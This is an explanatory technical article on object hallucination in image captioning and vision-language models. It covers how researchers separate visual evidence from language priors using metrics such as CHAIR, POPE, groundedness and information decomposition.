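# Telling Visual Evidence from Language Priors in Image Captioning Models

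## How a caption model produces a word

An image captioning model writes a sentence describing a picture, one word at a time. Each new word depends on both the image and the words before it, which makes some errors hard to explain. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which a model captioned a photograph of a meal "A plate of food with broccoli and a fork", although there was no fork in the photograph.

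The caption alone doesn't show whether the model produced "fork" because of the picture or because of the preceding words. The picture is a plausible source because cutlery usually lies near a plate of food and a small bright shape can pass for a fork. The wording is also plausible, since people who write "a plate of food with broccoli and a" quite often go on to write "fork". After a comparison with two simpler models, Rohrbach and colleagues thought the wording was the more likely source.

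### Encoder, decoder and prefix

Most caption models have two main parts: an encoder network, which turns the image's pixels into vectors (lists of numbers that summarise its content), and a decoder network, which produces the text. *Show and Tell* (Vinyals, Toshev and colleagues, 2014) set the pattern for early neural models. It used a convolutional network already trained to classify images as its encoder and an LSTM as its decoder. An LSTM is a kind of recurrent network, which reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a running summary, the hidden state, from each step to the next.

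The words of the caption so far form the prefix. At every step the decoder combines prefix and image and gives each word in its vocabulary a probability. After "A plate of food with broccoli and a", the word "fork" might get 0.20, "spoon" 0.10 and "carrot" 0.05, with thousands of other words sharing the rest (these figures are only illustrative). The program picks a word, adds it to the prefix and runs the decoder again, until the decoder produces a marker that ends the sentence. A start marker gives even the first word a prefix. The log probability of a whole caption *S* for an image *I* is therefore a sum over its words:

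$$\log p(S \mid I) = \sum_{t} \log p(S_t \mid I, S_0, \ldots, S_{t-1})$$

Each term is a single number for one word, conditioned on both the image and the prefix. It does not measure how much each contributed.

Which word appears in a caption also depends on the decoding method. Greedy decoding takes the most probable word at each step. Beam search keeps several partial captions and returns the one with the highest total score, so a word can end up in the caption because it made later words more probable. Vinyals and colleagues used beam search with 20 candidates. Greedy decoding scored 2 points lower on average on BLEU, which measures the overlap between a caption and human captions of the same image.

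### What the training rewards

The standard training material is MSCOCO, a collection of everyday photographs. Lin, Maire and colleagues (2014), in *Microsoft COCO*, wanted scenes with several objects in their usual surroundings. Searching for "dog" mostly returned large, centred dogs, so they searched the photo site Flickr for pairs such as "dog + car", and for objects together with scenes. The images contain 7.7 labelled objects on average, compared with 3.0 in ImageNet, the best-known earlier collection. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2015), in *Microsoft COCO Captions*, then had crowd workers write 413,915 captions for 82,783 training images, about five for each. The instructions asked for all the important parts of the scene, no unimportant details, and at least eight words. Co-occurrence is therefore built into both the photographs and the captions.

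During training the model receives an image and the opening words of a human caption, and an algorithm adjusts the network to make the human's next word more probable. The quantity it minimises, the loss, is the negative log probability of the correct words:

$$L(I,S) = -\sum_{t} \log p(S_t \mid I, S_0, \ldots, S_{t-1})$$

*Goal-driven text descriptions for images* (2021) explains that this procedure is called teacher forcing because the prefix always comes from the human caption, regardless of what the model would have produced. Suppose the human wrote "a knife and a fork". The loss falls when the probability of "fork" after "a knife and a" rises, and it falls by the same amount whether the network used the pixels or the word "knife" to predict it. The model can therefore lower the loss by learning which words go together.

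*Deep Captioning with Multimodal Recurrent Neural Networks (m-RNN)* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2014) gives a rough idea of how well word statistics alone predict captions. It compares the same network trained with and without the image on IAPR TC-12, a set of about 20,000 captioned photographs. Perplexity, the number of equally likely words that would leave the same uncertainty, was 6.92 with the image and 7.77 without it. The corresponding losses are 2.79 and 2.96 bits per word, so the image reduced the loss by only about 6 per cent. It made a larger difference to the generated sentences, whose score on BLEU-1, which counts single matching words, was 0.482 with the image and 0.307 without. A model can therefore predict human captions well on average and still describe the wrong picture. The captions in this collection are rather formulaic, often using "in the foreground" and "in the background",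 which probably makes the image look less useful than it would elsewhere.

The average also hides large differences between words. *Focusing Where Vision Matters* (2026), a study of training data for vision-language models, compares the loss on each token (a word or piece of a word) with and without the image, on the data used for the model LLaVA-1.5. Some tokens are equally predictable either way. The image helps most with colours, spatial relations and physical states, and less with function words. So when the prefix already makes an object name likely, training on that name does little to make the network use the image.

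After training, the model has no human caption to use as the prefix, so it uses its own output. Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015), in *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*, warned that early mistakes can then grow quickly, because a prefix with an error in it may be unlike anything in the training data. To address this, they chose at random, for each word during training, whether to feed in the human caption's word or the model's own. On MSCOCO this raised CIDEr, another score for agreement with human captions, from 89.5 to 92.1. Feeding in only the model's own words from the start of training lowered it to 49.7.

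Researchers can also use teacher forcing to take measurements from a trained model. They can feed the model any fixed text word by word and record the probability it gives each word, which lets them change the image while keeping the prefix exactly the same.

### Where the image enters

*From Captions to Visual Concepts and Back* (Fang, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes an early system that kept vision and language separate. Detectors for the 1,000 most common caption words were run over regions of the image. A separate language model, trained on over 400,000 descriptions, arranged the detected words into candidate sentences, and a final stage ranked them. The language model had learned, for example, that "running" is more likely than "talking" to follow "horse". If a caption from this system mentions a fork, one can check whether the "fork" detector fired. This helps show whether the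 word came from the image, because the language model could also add words that no detector had proposed. The check is not conclusive, because the detectors were trained on captions that didn't mark where objects were in the image, so the "fork" detector could respond to a laid table rather than to a fork itself.

Later designs gave up this separation and trained one network from end to end. Tanti, Gatt and Camilleri (2018), in *Where to put the Image in an Image Caption Generator*, sort the recurrent models by the point at which the image comes in:

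| Design | What happens to the image |
|---|---|
| Init-inject | It sets the first hidden state of the recurrent network |
| Pre-inject | It goes in before the caption, as if it were the first word |
| Par-inject | It goes in together with the words, usually at every step |
| Merge | It stays outside the recurrent network and joins the encoded prefix afterwards |

Show and Tell, by Vinyals and colleagues, is a pre-inject model. LRCN, which *Going Beneath the Surface* (2019) compares with it, attaches the image features to the previous word at each step. Vinyals and colleagues found that repeating the image at every step made results worse, because the network picked up noise in the image and overfitted. Mao and colleagues preferred merging, and their m-RNN is a merge model. Tanti and colleagues compared the designs on the same data and found no great difference in performance.

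The choice between inject and merge designs affects what a researcher can inspect. In an inject model, the hidden state mixes image and word information from early on. The recurrent part of a merge model handles only language, so researchers can study it as a language component. But a later layer adds the image and language information together before any word gets its probability, so the output is as mixed as in an inject model.

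Most current vision-language models have a different design, which *LRCP* (2026) summarises as a vision encoder, a projector and a large language model. The projector maps the image vectors into the space in which the language model represents words. The resulting vectors are called visual tokens, which *CWCD* (2026) compares to "visual words", and they usually come before the text. *The Alignment Illusion in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes how visual and text tokens then pass through the same layers, where a mechanism called attention lets each position use information from those before it. In this design, the prediction for each token depends on the visual tokens, the user's prompt and the prefix.

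The model can therefore use the image at every step. The training signal has changed less. The loss covers only text tokens, as the *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (2026) states, and giving the correct word a higher probability still lowers the loss, whether that probability comes from the image or from the preceding words. The language model has also learned more before caption training than an LSTM had. *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual order of training, in which the language model learns from text alone before developers connect it to a vision encoder. It therefore has expectations about what follows "a plate of food with" before it processes any image.

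### Counting objects that are not there

Object hallucination means naming an object that is not in the image. Rohrbach and colleagues introduced CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance) to measure it. The metric has two versions, one that counts objects and one that counts captions:

$$\text{CHAIR-I} = \frac{\text{hallucinated objects}}{\text{all objects mentioned}} \qquad \text{CHAIR-S} = \frac{\text{captions with a hallucinated object}}{\text{all captions}}$$

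Two models' captions for one photograph illustrate the CHAIR metrics. The first is "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench", but the photograph has no bench. The second is "A woman is talking on a cell phone." The first caption mentions three objects (person, cell phone and bench) and the second mentions two. One of the five object mentions is hallucinated, so CHAIR-I is 20 per cent. One of the two captions contains a hallucinated object, so CHAIR-S is 50 per cent. The caption with the bench had the higher CIDEr score, 0.87 against 0.54.

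To automate the count, Rohrbach and colleagues restricted it to the 80 object categories for which MSCOCO has outlines. These include fork and broccoli but not plate or candle, so a hallucinated candle would go uncounted. A list of synonyms maps other words onto the categories, so that "player" counts as a person. *Plausible May Not Be Faithful* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of "puppy", "chihuahua" and "poodle", which all count as "dog". An object counts as present if either the outlines or the human captions include it. Using only one of these sources makes the measured hallucination rate too high, because people leave visible objects out of their captions, and the outlines lack some objects that people mention, such as a coffee table that they call a "table" but the annotators did not label as a dining table.

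CHAIR finds errors but doesn't identify their cause. It also misses cases where a model relies on language priors and happens to be right. If a model produces "fork" from its language prior alone and there is a fork on the table, CHAIR counts the caption as correct.

Nor can one compare CHAIR figures across years without looking at caption length. The captions that Rohrbach and colleagues studied averaged about nine words, and between 7.4 and 17.7 per cent of them contained a hallucinated object, depending on the model. Vision-language models often write whole paragraphs. Li and colleagues gave several of them two prompts with nearly the same meaning, one asking for a "short caption" and the other for a "brief description":

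| Model | Prompt | Average words | CHAIR-I (%) | CHAIR-S (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | short caption | 64.3 | 10.5 | 32.7 |
| LLaVA | brief description | 90.7 | 18.8 | 62.7 |
| MiniGPT-4 | short caption | 24.7 | 6.7 | 9.5 |
| MiniGPT-4 | brief description | 116.2 | 9.2 | 31.5 |
| InstructBLIP | short caption | 8.5 | 2.6 | 3.7 |
| InstructBLIP | brief description | 7.5 | 2.5 | 3.4 |

CHAIR-S rises with caption length partly because longer captions mention more objects. If each mentioned object independently has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, a caption with two objects contains an error about 10 per cent of the time, and a caption with ten objects about 40 per cent. A model with a CHAIR-S of 30 per cent on long descriptions is therefore not necessarily worse than a 2018 captioner at 15 per cent. But CHAIR-I also rose for LLaVA and MiniGPT-4, so a larger share of the objects mentioned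 in their longer captions was wrong.

Li and colleagues proposed to avoid the problem by asking models direct questions. Their test, POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), scores answers to yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a fork in the image?" Half of the questions concern objects that are present. The other half concern absent objects, which are sampled at random, from objects that are frequent in the whole dataset ("popular"), or from objects that often accompany the ones in the picture ("adversarial"). *Efficient Contrastive Decoding with Probabilistic Hallucination Detection* (2025) describes a version of POPE that covers three datasets, with 500 images each and six questions per image for each kind of sampling, or 27,000 questions in all. Some early models did badly even on random objects. LLaVA answered yes to 95 per cent of those questions and was right on 54 per cent,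 when guessing would get about 50 per cent right.

POPE's adversarial questions are based on a pattern that Li and colleagues had found in captions. In images with a dining table, 56 to 66 per cent of the hallucinated objects, depending on the model, belonged to the ten categories that most often appear with dining tables. These hallucinations seem to come from association, but the pattern does not show whether the trigger is the word "table" in the prefix or the table in the image. POPE cannot show this either, because its questions replace the caption's prefix with a prompt that already names the object being asked about.

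## What counts as visual evidence and what as a language prior

We can partly tell whether "fork" came from the picture or from the preceding words by comparing how likely the word was given both inputs with how likely it would have been with either one missing. This comparison requires three distributions. In the table, *w* is the word, *I* is the image and *c* is the prefix.

| Distribution | What it depends on | What estimates it |
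|---|---|---|
| $p(w \mid I, c)$ | Image and prefix | The caption model |
| $p(w \mid c)$ | Prefix only | A language-only model, or the caption model without its image |
| $p(w \mid I)$ | Image only | An image-only model |

The language prior is $p(w \mid c)$. The image-only distribution differs slightly from the other two because, without a prefix, there is no next position to fill. An image-only model therefore normally estimates whether a word belongs anywhere in the caption. It can give "fork" and "plate" 0.9 each, whereas next-word probabilities add up to 1. One can compare how the models rank objects, but subtracting one probability from the other would mean little.

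### How much the image adds

The other two distributions do allow subtraction. Adding the log of the prior to the caption model's log probability, and taking it away again, gives:

$$\log p(w \mid I, c) = \log p(w \mid c) + \big[\log p(w \mid I, c) - \log p(w \mid c)\big]$$

The term in brackets is the word's groundedness. The name comes from *A Grounded Typology of Word Classes* (Haley, Goldwater and Ponti, 2024), which uses the measure to compare nouns, verbs and other word classes across 30 languages. With base-2 logarithms, the unit is the bit, as in *Visual groundedness as an organizing principle for word class*, a later paper by the same researchers. One bit means the image doubled the word's probability.

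As it stands the equation is true of any two distributions. Bayes' rule gives it a meaning:

$$p(w \mid I, c) = p(w \mid c) \times \frac{p(I \mid w, c)}{p(I \mid c)}$$

The fraction is the probability of this picture given the prefix and the word *w*, divided by its probability given the prefix alone. It measures how well the image fits the word, and the rule multiplies the prior by that fit. Groundedness is the logarithm of the fraction. *Guiding image captioning models toward more specific captions* (Kornblith, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses the same identity for whole captions. There, the logarithm is the pointwise mutual information between caption and image, which equals the sum of the groundedness values of the caption's words. The rule describes how the network's outputs with and without the image are related, and the network does not have to multiply a prior by a fit internally for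 it to hold.

Three cases with invented numbers show what the measure picks up:

| Word | Without the image | With the image | Factor | Groundedness (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "broccoli", visible on the plate | 0.01 | 0.40 | 40 | 5.3 |
| "fork", after "broccoli and a" | 0.30 | 0.35 | 1.17 | 0.2 |
| "sink", in a kitchen without one | 0.20 | 0.50 | 2.5 | 1.3 |

"Broccoli" is unlikely from the words alone, so nearly all of its probability depends on the picture. "Fork" is almost as likely without the picture as with it. "Sink" is harder to classify because the picture more than doubled its probability, even though it contains no sink.

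A word can also have low groundedness because it was already likely without the image. A word with a prior probability of 0.30 can gain at most 1.7 bits, since no probability exceeds 1, so even a perfectly clear photograph of a fork could not give "fork" the groundedness of "broccoli". Haley and colleagues point out that "zebra" scores higher than "woman" on average, although both words name concrete, visible things, because "zebra" is harder to guess. To correct for this, they divide groundedness by the word's surprisal without the image, which is the negative log of its prior probability. The image then accounts for 80 per cent of the surprisal for "broccoli", 57 per cent for "sink" and 13 per cent for "fork".

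Groundedness also depends on the choice of language-only model. A model that has seen few captions may give typical caption words too little probability, which makes the image look more informative than it is. If such a model gave "fork" a probability of 0.05 instead of 0.30, the word's groundedness would rise from 0.2 to 2.8 bits without any change in the caption model. To avoid this, Haley and colleagues used two versions of the same pretrained network, both trained on the same captions, one with the images and one without.

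### The object and its surroundings

Visual evidence is whatever in the image changes a word's probability. It includes the object itself, such as the green florets on the plate, and scene context, such as the worktop and cupboards that make a sink likely. Groundedness does not separate the two, because the comparison adds or removes the whole image.

*SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) measured how strongly surroundings affect vision-language models. For each object, GPT-4 listed items that often appear with it, and an object detector ranked photographs by how clearly they showed each item. The researchers then asked the models whether the object was present in each of the 100 highest-ranked and 100 lowest-ranked photographs. In the hallucination test, none of the photographs contained the object. On MSCOCO, GPT-4o-mini wrongly answered yes in 11.2 per cent of cases with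 the associated item and 1.4 per cent without it. For Qwen3.5, the figures were 6.8 and 0.3 per cent.

The questions were the same in both conditions, so the difference must come from the images. Hosseini and colleagues kept the cue with the largest effect for each object, so the size of the difference reflects strong cues rather than typical surroundings. They also found that context helps models recognise objects that are present. Llama-3.2 recognised fire hydrants in 96 per cent of street scenes but in 83 per cent of unusual settings such as a warehouse.

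Merlo, Takmaz and colleagues (2025), in *Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)*, separated the object from its scene more directly. They replaced objects in photographs with others that fitted the scene well, moderately or badly, and added visual noise to the object or its surroundings. The models had to name the object in a marked region. With half-strength noise over the object, accuracy was about 50 per cent for original objects and replacements of the same type, but near zero for other replacements, evidently because the surroundings helped the models guess what belonged there. For objects that fitted badly, accuracy rose with more noise in the surroundings, which suggests that the scene had been misleading the models.

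Whether scene context counts as "visual" is debatable. A model might recognise a kitchen from the pixels and then predict a sink because its language component learned from text that kitchens have sinks. By the definition used here this is still visual evidence, because a different picture would have changed the probability. The association can also be present in the vision encoder. Hosseini and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the output of a vision encoder alone, and these recognised objects better in their usual surroundings, by about 6 percentage points on average.

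### Why image and language do not separate cleanly

The image and the prefix often predict the same word. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the model gives "fork" as the next word a probability of 0.01 with neither input, 0.30 with either one alone, and 0.35 with both. The rise from 0.01 to 0.35 is 5.1 bits. If the prefix is added first, it accounts for 4.9 bits and the image for 0.2. Adding the image first reverses these figures. By convention, groundedness is calculated with the prefix first, so it counts everything the two inputs share as language's contribution. A low value therefore doesn't prove that the image was uninformative.

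Visual evidence and the language prior can also interact. If a photograph shows a red bus and a yellow taxi, it supports "bus" after "a red" and "taxi" after "a yellow". How much the photograph supports "bus" therefore depends on the prefix, the words so far. Experiments that change the image and the prefix both separately and together can detect this interaction.

Evidence from text and image adds up neatly only under a strong assumption. *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers* (2026) sets it out for a choice between two answers, using log odds (the logarithm of one answer's probability divided by the other's):

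$$\text{log odds given both} = \text{prior log odds} + \text{text evidence} + \text{visual evidence}$$

The sum is valid if text and image are independent once the answer is known. In the "fork" example, each input alone multiplies the odds of "fork" by about 42. Two independent inputs of that strength would raise its probability to 0.95, but the invented model reaches only 0.35, so the text and image would have to provide much of the same information.

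Such overlap is expected in captioning, because the model wrote the prefix while it had access to the image. "Broccoli" gained 5.3 bits from the picture, and its presence in the caption makes "fork" more likely, so the prior of 0.30 for "fork" indirectly contains visual information. *Multi-Modal Hallucination Control by Visual Information Grounding* (Favero, Zancato and colleagues, 2024) gives a real example in which a model without the image still assigned "kitchen" a very high probability, because the caption had already described enough of the scene. Haley and colleagues found something similar with "shore", which tends to follow words such as "boat", "lake" or "surfers".

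Groundedness thus attributes a piece of visual information to the first word that conveys it, and later words that follow from that word look like products of language. For the same photograph, "fork" would have a much higher groundedness in a caption that began "A fork and a plate". Haley and colleagues expect the effect to be small when averaged over all the contexts of a word class, but it can be large for a single word in a single caption. The prefix can also pass on errors. If the model has misread a picture of a laboratory and written "kitchen", that error raises the language prior for "sink".

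The last difficulty is that relying on a prior is often sensible. When a blurred shape fits a fork and a spoon equally well, the fraction in Bayes' rule is the same for both words, and the prior ought to decide. People who combine cues from different senses give less weight to the less reliable cue, and vision-language models do something similar. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) describes a test that weakened the colour information in an image and compared six models' answers to questions that did and did not name the object. In five of the six, the pull of the language prior grew as the colour became less clear, from 6–12 per cent of the neutral answer to 10–36 per cent. Whether the models gave the prior the right weight remains open, because the Bayesian prediction that would have served as the standard failed a calibration check.

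Whether a word is driven by language or by the image therefore doesn't determine whether it is correct, as the "sink" example shows. Favero and colleagues similarly note that words such as conjunctions and prepositions depend little on the image but are no more likely to be hallucinated as a result.

### Prediction, change and cause

People who say that a word "came from" the language prior may have any of three questions in mind:

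| Question | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|
| Which input predicts the word? | The probabilities given by language-only and image-only models |
| Which input changes the word when someone alters it? | The caption model's output after an edit to one input, with the other held fixed |
| Which input caused this particular error? | Edits to the very caption and image in which the error occurred |

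The answers can differ even for one word. Suppose "spoon" has a probability of 0.32 and "fork" 0.30 without the image, and 0.25 and 0.35 with it. The prefix predicts "fork" quite well, and the image adds only 0.2 bits. Yet under greedy decoding, the image changes the output from "spoon" to "fork". If there is no fork in the photograph, the image has caused an error that most measures would attribute to language.

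If a picture of a laid table and the words "a knife and a" are each enough to make "fork" the model's top choice, changing only one of them leaves "fork" in place. A researcher who tested only one input would wrongly conclude that that input had no influence. An error may also need both inputs, in which case correcting either would remove it, and it can't be attributed to one alone.

Whether an image caused an error also depends on what the image is compared with. "The image caused the error" means that a different image would have prevented it. Whether this is true may depend on the replacement, which could be a blank image, an unrelated street scene or the same kitchen with a different worktop. Finding that a model's hallucinations often match its language prior does not establish what caused any particular hallucination.

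### Unique, redundant and synergistic information

Partial information decomposition, which Williams and Beer proposed in 2010, divides the information from two sources into three kinds. Unique information is available from only one source, as when the picture alone shows that a plate is blue. Redundant information is available from either source, as when the laid table and the words both predict "fork". Synergistic information is available only when the sources are combined. *GeoPID* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates synergy with a photograph of an untidy bedroom and a text that praises its tidiness. Only someone who has both can tell that the text is sarcastic.

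An extreme case is a coded message and its key. *Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (2026) gives an example where one source is a bit scrambled with a random bit and the other is the random bit itself. Neither source alone gives any information about the original bit, but together they determine it completely.

With $X_V$ for the visual source, $X_L$ for the language source and $Y$ for the answer, the total information splits into a redundant part $R$, two unique parts $U_V$ and $U_L$, and a synergistic part $S$:

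$$I(X_V, X_L; Y) = R + U_V + U_L + S$$

$$I(X_V; Y) = R + U_V \qquad I(X_L; Y) = R + U_L$$

The information the image adds once the language source is known therefore equals $U_V + S$. Average groundedness estimates this quantity for the next word of a caption, so it combines what only the image provides with what the image and prefix provide jointly, and leaves out redundant information.

The three equations have four unknowns, so the split needs a further rule, and researchers disagree about which to use. In *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models*, Xiu, Luo and Nakayama (2026) consider every way the two sources could combine while each keeps its own relation to the answer. They treat the smallest total information among these combinations as the amount that can be explained without synergy, and count any excess over it as synergy. *Towards Understanding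 Modality Interaction in Multimodal Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (2026) uses the same definition and extends the approach to video with sound.

Xiu and colleagues applied it to 26 models and four multiple-choice tests. They ran each model normally, then with noise in place of the text, and then with noise in place of the image, to get the three distributions described above. Redundant and vision-unique information were small throughout. On POPE, the yes-or-no test for absent objects, models with more synergy were more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.74), while language-unique information had no relation to accuracy. Models with more synergy also lost more accuracy when the researchers removed the image. This last result is weaker support than it seems, because synergy and the loss of accuracy both depend on comparing a model's answers with and without the image.

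POPE's format also favours synergy, because the question gives no information about the picture, and the picture alone doesn't indicate which object the question concerns. A caption prefix, by contrast, already describes part of the picture. Xiu and colleagues did not cover open-ended captions, because their method needs a fixed list of possible answers.

Wu, Zhang and Zhou (2026) reported what looks like the opposite result in *How Vision Becomes Language*. In LLaVA-1.5, a model that Xiu and colleagues also tested, about 82 per cent of the information at the final layer was unique to language. Synergy averaged about 6 per cent in their detailed results, although the figure in their abstract is below 2 per cent. The two studies use different rules for redundancy, and they also define the language input differently. Xiu and colleagues used the text as it enters the model, while Wu and colleagues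 used the network's internal values at the positions of the question's words, layer by layer. By the last layers, those positions have absorbed information from the image, so "language-unique" in Wu and colleagues' sense includes visual evidence that has moved into the text positions, much as "broccoli" carries visual evidence into a caption's prefix.

Kim and colleagues separate the sources by looking for directions in the network's internal values that visual tokens use and text tokens do not. Across 22 models, when the question required the image, the information along these vision-only directions was stronger for correct answers than for incorrect ones. This fits the idea that models go wrong when they make too little use of information found only in the picture, but the correlation could also arise because some pictures are easier to read.

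In *Self-Captioning Multimodal Interaction Tuning*, Ryan, Ip and colleagues (2026) report the experiment that comes closest to a caption model reading its own prefix. They took memes labelled as hateful or not, had a vision-language model describe each image, and added the description to the meme's text. In the training data, redundant information about the label rose by 319 per cent and vision-unique information fell by 51 per cent, while random text changed them by only 23 and 2 per cent. The images had not changed, but the text now provided some of the information that had previously been available only from them. On unseen test data the effect was smaller: redundant information rose by 88 per cent and vision-unique information fell by 27 per cent, against 31 and 9 per cent for random text.

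## Comparing captions with image-only and language-only models

To find out why the caption mentioned a fork that wasn't in the picture, Rohrbach and colleagues trained two more models, one given only the picture and one given only the preceding words, and checked which would have predicted "fork". If the language-only model would make the same errors as the caption model, the caption model probably relied too much on its language prior. If the image-only model would make them, the caption model more likely misidentified something in the picture.

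### Two scores for an object word

The image-only model is a classifier that uses the same visual features as the caption models. For each of the 80 MSCOCO object categories, it estimates the probability that the object is in the image. This probability is the image consistency of the word for that object.

The language-only model is an LSTM trained on MSCOCO captions, which predicts each word from the words before it. Here Rohrbach and colleagues used ranks instead of probabilities. They sorted the LSTM's predictions from most to least probable, and took the reciprocal of the caption word's rank *R* as its language consistency:

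$$\text{image consistency}(w) = p(w \mid I) \qquad \text{language consistency}(w) = \frac{1}{R(w \mid c)}$$

The LSTM's first choice therefore scores 1, its second choice 0.5 and its tenth choice 0.1.

After "A plate of food with broccoli and a", the LSTM's top three predictions were "fork", "spoon" and "bowl", so "fork" has the highest possible language consistency. For the photograph, the classifier predicted bowl, broccoli, carrot and dining table, but not fork. Rohrbach and colleagues therefore thought the wording was the more likely source of "fork". If the caption had ended in "bowl", which is on both lists, the comparison would not have clearly favoured either explanation.

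### Taking one captioner apart

One example proves little, so Rohrbach and colleagues looked for a pattern across models that hallucinate at different rates. Published captioners differ in too many ways for a clean comparison, so the researchers took a single captioner, TopDown, and removed its parts one at a time until it was equivalent to FC, a much simpler design. One of TopDown's two LSTM layers directs attention, which weights regions of the image differently at each word, and the other produces the words.

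| Version | What changed from the row above | CIDEr | CHAIR-S (%) | CHAIR-I (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full TopDown | | 103.4 | 10.8 | 7.5 |
| No attention | All image regions get the same weight | 99.7 | 14.2 | 9.5 |
| No spatial features | The model gets one summary of the whole image instead of features for each region | 81.3 | 25.7 | 17.8 |
| Single layer | One LSTM replaces the two | 80.2 | 25.7 | 18.2 |
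| FC | The image goes in only at the start, not at every word | 85.1 | 23.6 | 15.8 |

Removing attention raised CHAIR-S by 3.4 percentage points, and removing the spatial features raised it by another 11.5. Most of the advantage of attention models thus seems to come from having separate information about each region rather than from the attention mechanism. The second LSTM layer made no difference to CHAIR-S.

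The last step is odd. FC, which receives the image only once, hallucinated slightly less than the single-layer version, which receives it at every word and so should be less likely to stray from it. Rohrbach and colleagues suspect that a model without spatial detail overfits when it receives the image repeatedly, as Vinyals and colleagues had found with their own model.

These rates are comparable only with one another. In the same paper's main comparison of complete captioners, TopDown had a CHAIR-S of 8.4 per cent and FC had 15.4 per cent, a gap of 7 points instead of nearly 13.

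Rohrbach and colleagues then calculated the two consistency scores for all five versions and plotted them next to the hallucination rates. The versions that hallucinated less tended to make errors consistent with the image-only model, while those that hallucinated more tended to make errors consistent with the language-only model. The researchers concluded that captioners with less hallucination are better at incorporating information from the image into the sentence.

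They also followed FC through its training. Its errors were closer to those of the language-only model at the beginning and to those of the image-only model towards the end, which suggests that a captioner learns to write fluently before it learns to use the picture. This order is plausible because learning common phrases lowers the loss on almost every caption, whereas learning to recognise a fork lowers it only on the few captions that mention one. However, the finding comes from a single design, and one of the weaker ones.

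### New combinations of objects

In the standard MSCOCO split, test images resemble training images, so a model that has learned to mention a bed whenever there is a cat will often be right. The Robust split makes such associations less useful by dividing MSCOCO so that no pair of objects mentioned together in the test captions also appears together in the training or validation captions. For instance, the training images might show dogs with frisbees and cats with beds, while a test image shows a dog on a bed.

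| Captioner | CHAIR-S, standard (%) | CHAIR-S, Robust (%) | CHAIR-I, standard (%) | CHAIR-I, Robust (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FC | 15.4 | 21.3 | 11.0 | 15.3 |
| Att2In | 10.8 | 14.1 | 7.9 | 10.1 |
| TopDown | 8.4 | 11.3 | 6.1 | 7.9 |
| Neural Baby Talk | 7.4 | 6.2 | 5.4 | 4.2 |

CHAIR-S rose by about a third for FC, TopDown and Att2In, another attention model. Neural Baby Talk, which builds its sentences around an object detector's output, seems to have improved. Rohrbach and colleagues don't consider its result fair, because the detector had been trained on images from the Robust test set. They also tried a split that leaves certain objects out of the training data altogether, and TopDown's CHAIR-S rose from 8.4 to 12.1 per cent on it.

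The five versions of TopDown also had lower image consistency on the Robust split than on the standard one, while language consistency was about the same in all of them. Rohrbach and colleagues suggest that all the models are heavily biased by language, and that unfamiliar combinations reveal this bias.

Image consistency may also have fallen because of the classifier. If the classifier was also trained on the Robust training images, the test combinations were new to it too. It may then have given lower probabilities to objects in unfamiliar combinations, even when the objects were present. Image consistency would then have fallen even if the caption models had used the picture exactly as before.

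### From resemblance to cause

The link between hallucination and language-like errors rests on five versions of one captioner. Two have a CHAIR-S of 10.8 and 14.2 per cent, and the other three lie between 23.6 and 25.7 per cent. The two groups differ mainly in their access to spatial features. A model that receives only coarse information about the image is likely to rely on its language prior. The language-like errors may therefore result from poor visual input, and if so, a better image encoder would reduce them without any change to how the model handles language.

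A better test would keep the visual input the same and change the hallucination rate in some other way. Rohrbach and colleagues had two models suitable for this test. When they trained TopDown to maximise CIDEr directly, rather than to predict the next word of a human caption, its CIDEr score rose from 107.6 to 117.2 and its CHAIR-S from 8.4 to 13.6 per cent. If the extra errors had been mostly language-like, they would have been stronger evidence for the role of the prior, because the model's visual features had not changed. But Rohrbach and colleagues reported consistency scores only for the five versions of TopDown.

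The way they scored whole captions may also be a problem. They describe the scores as measures of a model's errors but define a caption's score as an average over all the MSCOCO objects it mentions. If those include correctly named objects, a model that hallucinates less will almost automatically have a higher image consistency, because more of the objects it names are in the image for the classifier to detect. The pattern across the five versions would then partly reflect how often each version hallucinates.

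A word's image consistency and language consistency are not directly comparable because they are on different scales. Image consistency is a probability, so a score of 0.5 means that the classifier gives the object a 50 per cent chance of being in the image. Language consistency depends on rank, so a word scores 0.5 if it was the LSTM's second choice, whether its probability was 0.45 or 0.05. Ranks can also exaggerate small differences. If the LSTM's top two words are "fork" at 0.21 and "spoon" at 0.20, "fork" scores 1, but it scores only 0.5 if the two probabilities are swapped. The scores are therefore useful for comparing models, or one model at different stages of training, but not for measuring how much language priors contributed to a given word.

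Image consistency can be high even when the classifier found nothing that looks like the object. The classifier learned from photographs of everyday scenes, so it may give "fork" a high probability because the table is laid. *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk* (2018) describes a test for this, in which MSCOCO classifiers are trained on images that contain at least two objects and tested on images with only one, so that the objects that usually appear with it are missing. The researchers also tested the classifiers on 1,071 images, covering 29 MSCOCO categories, from UnRel, a collection of photographs that show objects in unusual settings. A classifier that depends on context should do worse on both tests than on ordinary images, and the classifiers that Hosseini and colleagues trained did depend on context.

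Image consistency thus reflects both the object itself and the scene context, and errors from these two sources need different remedies. Sharper visual features may help a captioner that mistakes a bright knife for a fork, but they may not help one that writes "fork" because the table is set for a meal.

Many errors will also score high on both measures. Given a photograph of a kitchen without a sink, both TopDown and Neural Baby Talk wrote "A kitchen with a stove and a sink". A classifier would predict a sink from the rest of the room, as would a language model from the other words in the caption. Other errors will score low on both, such as when a captioner misreads a detail that the classifier gets right and writes a word that is unusual in that position. An average over thousands of captions does not show how common either case is.

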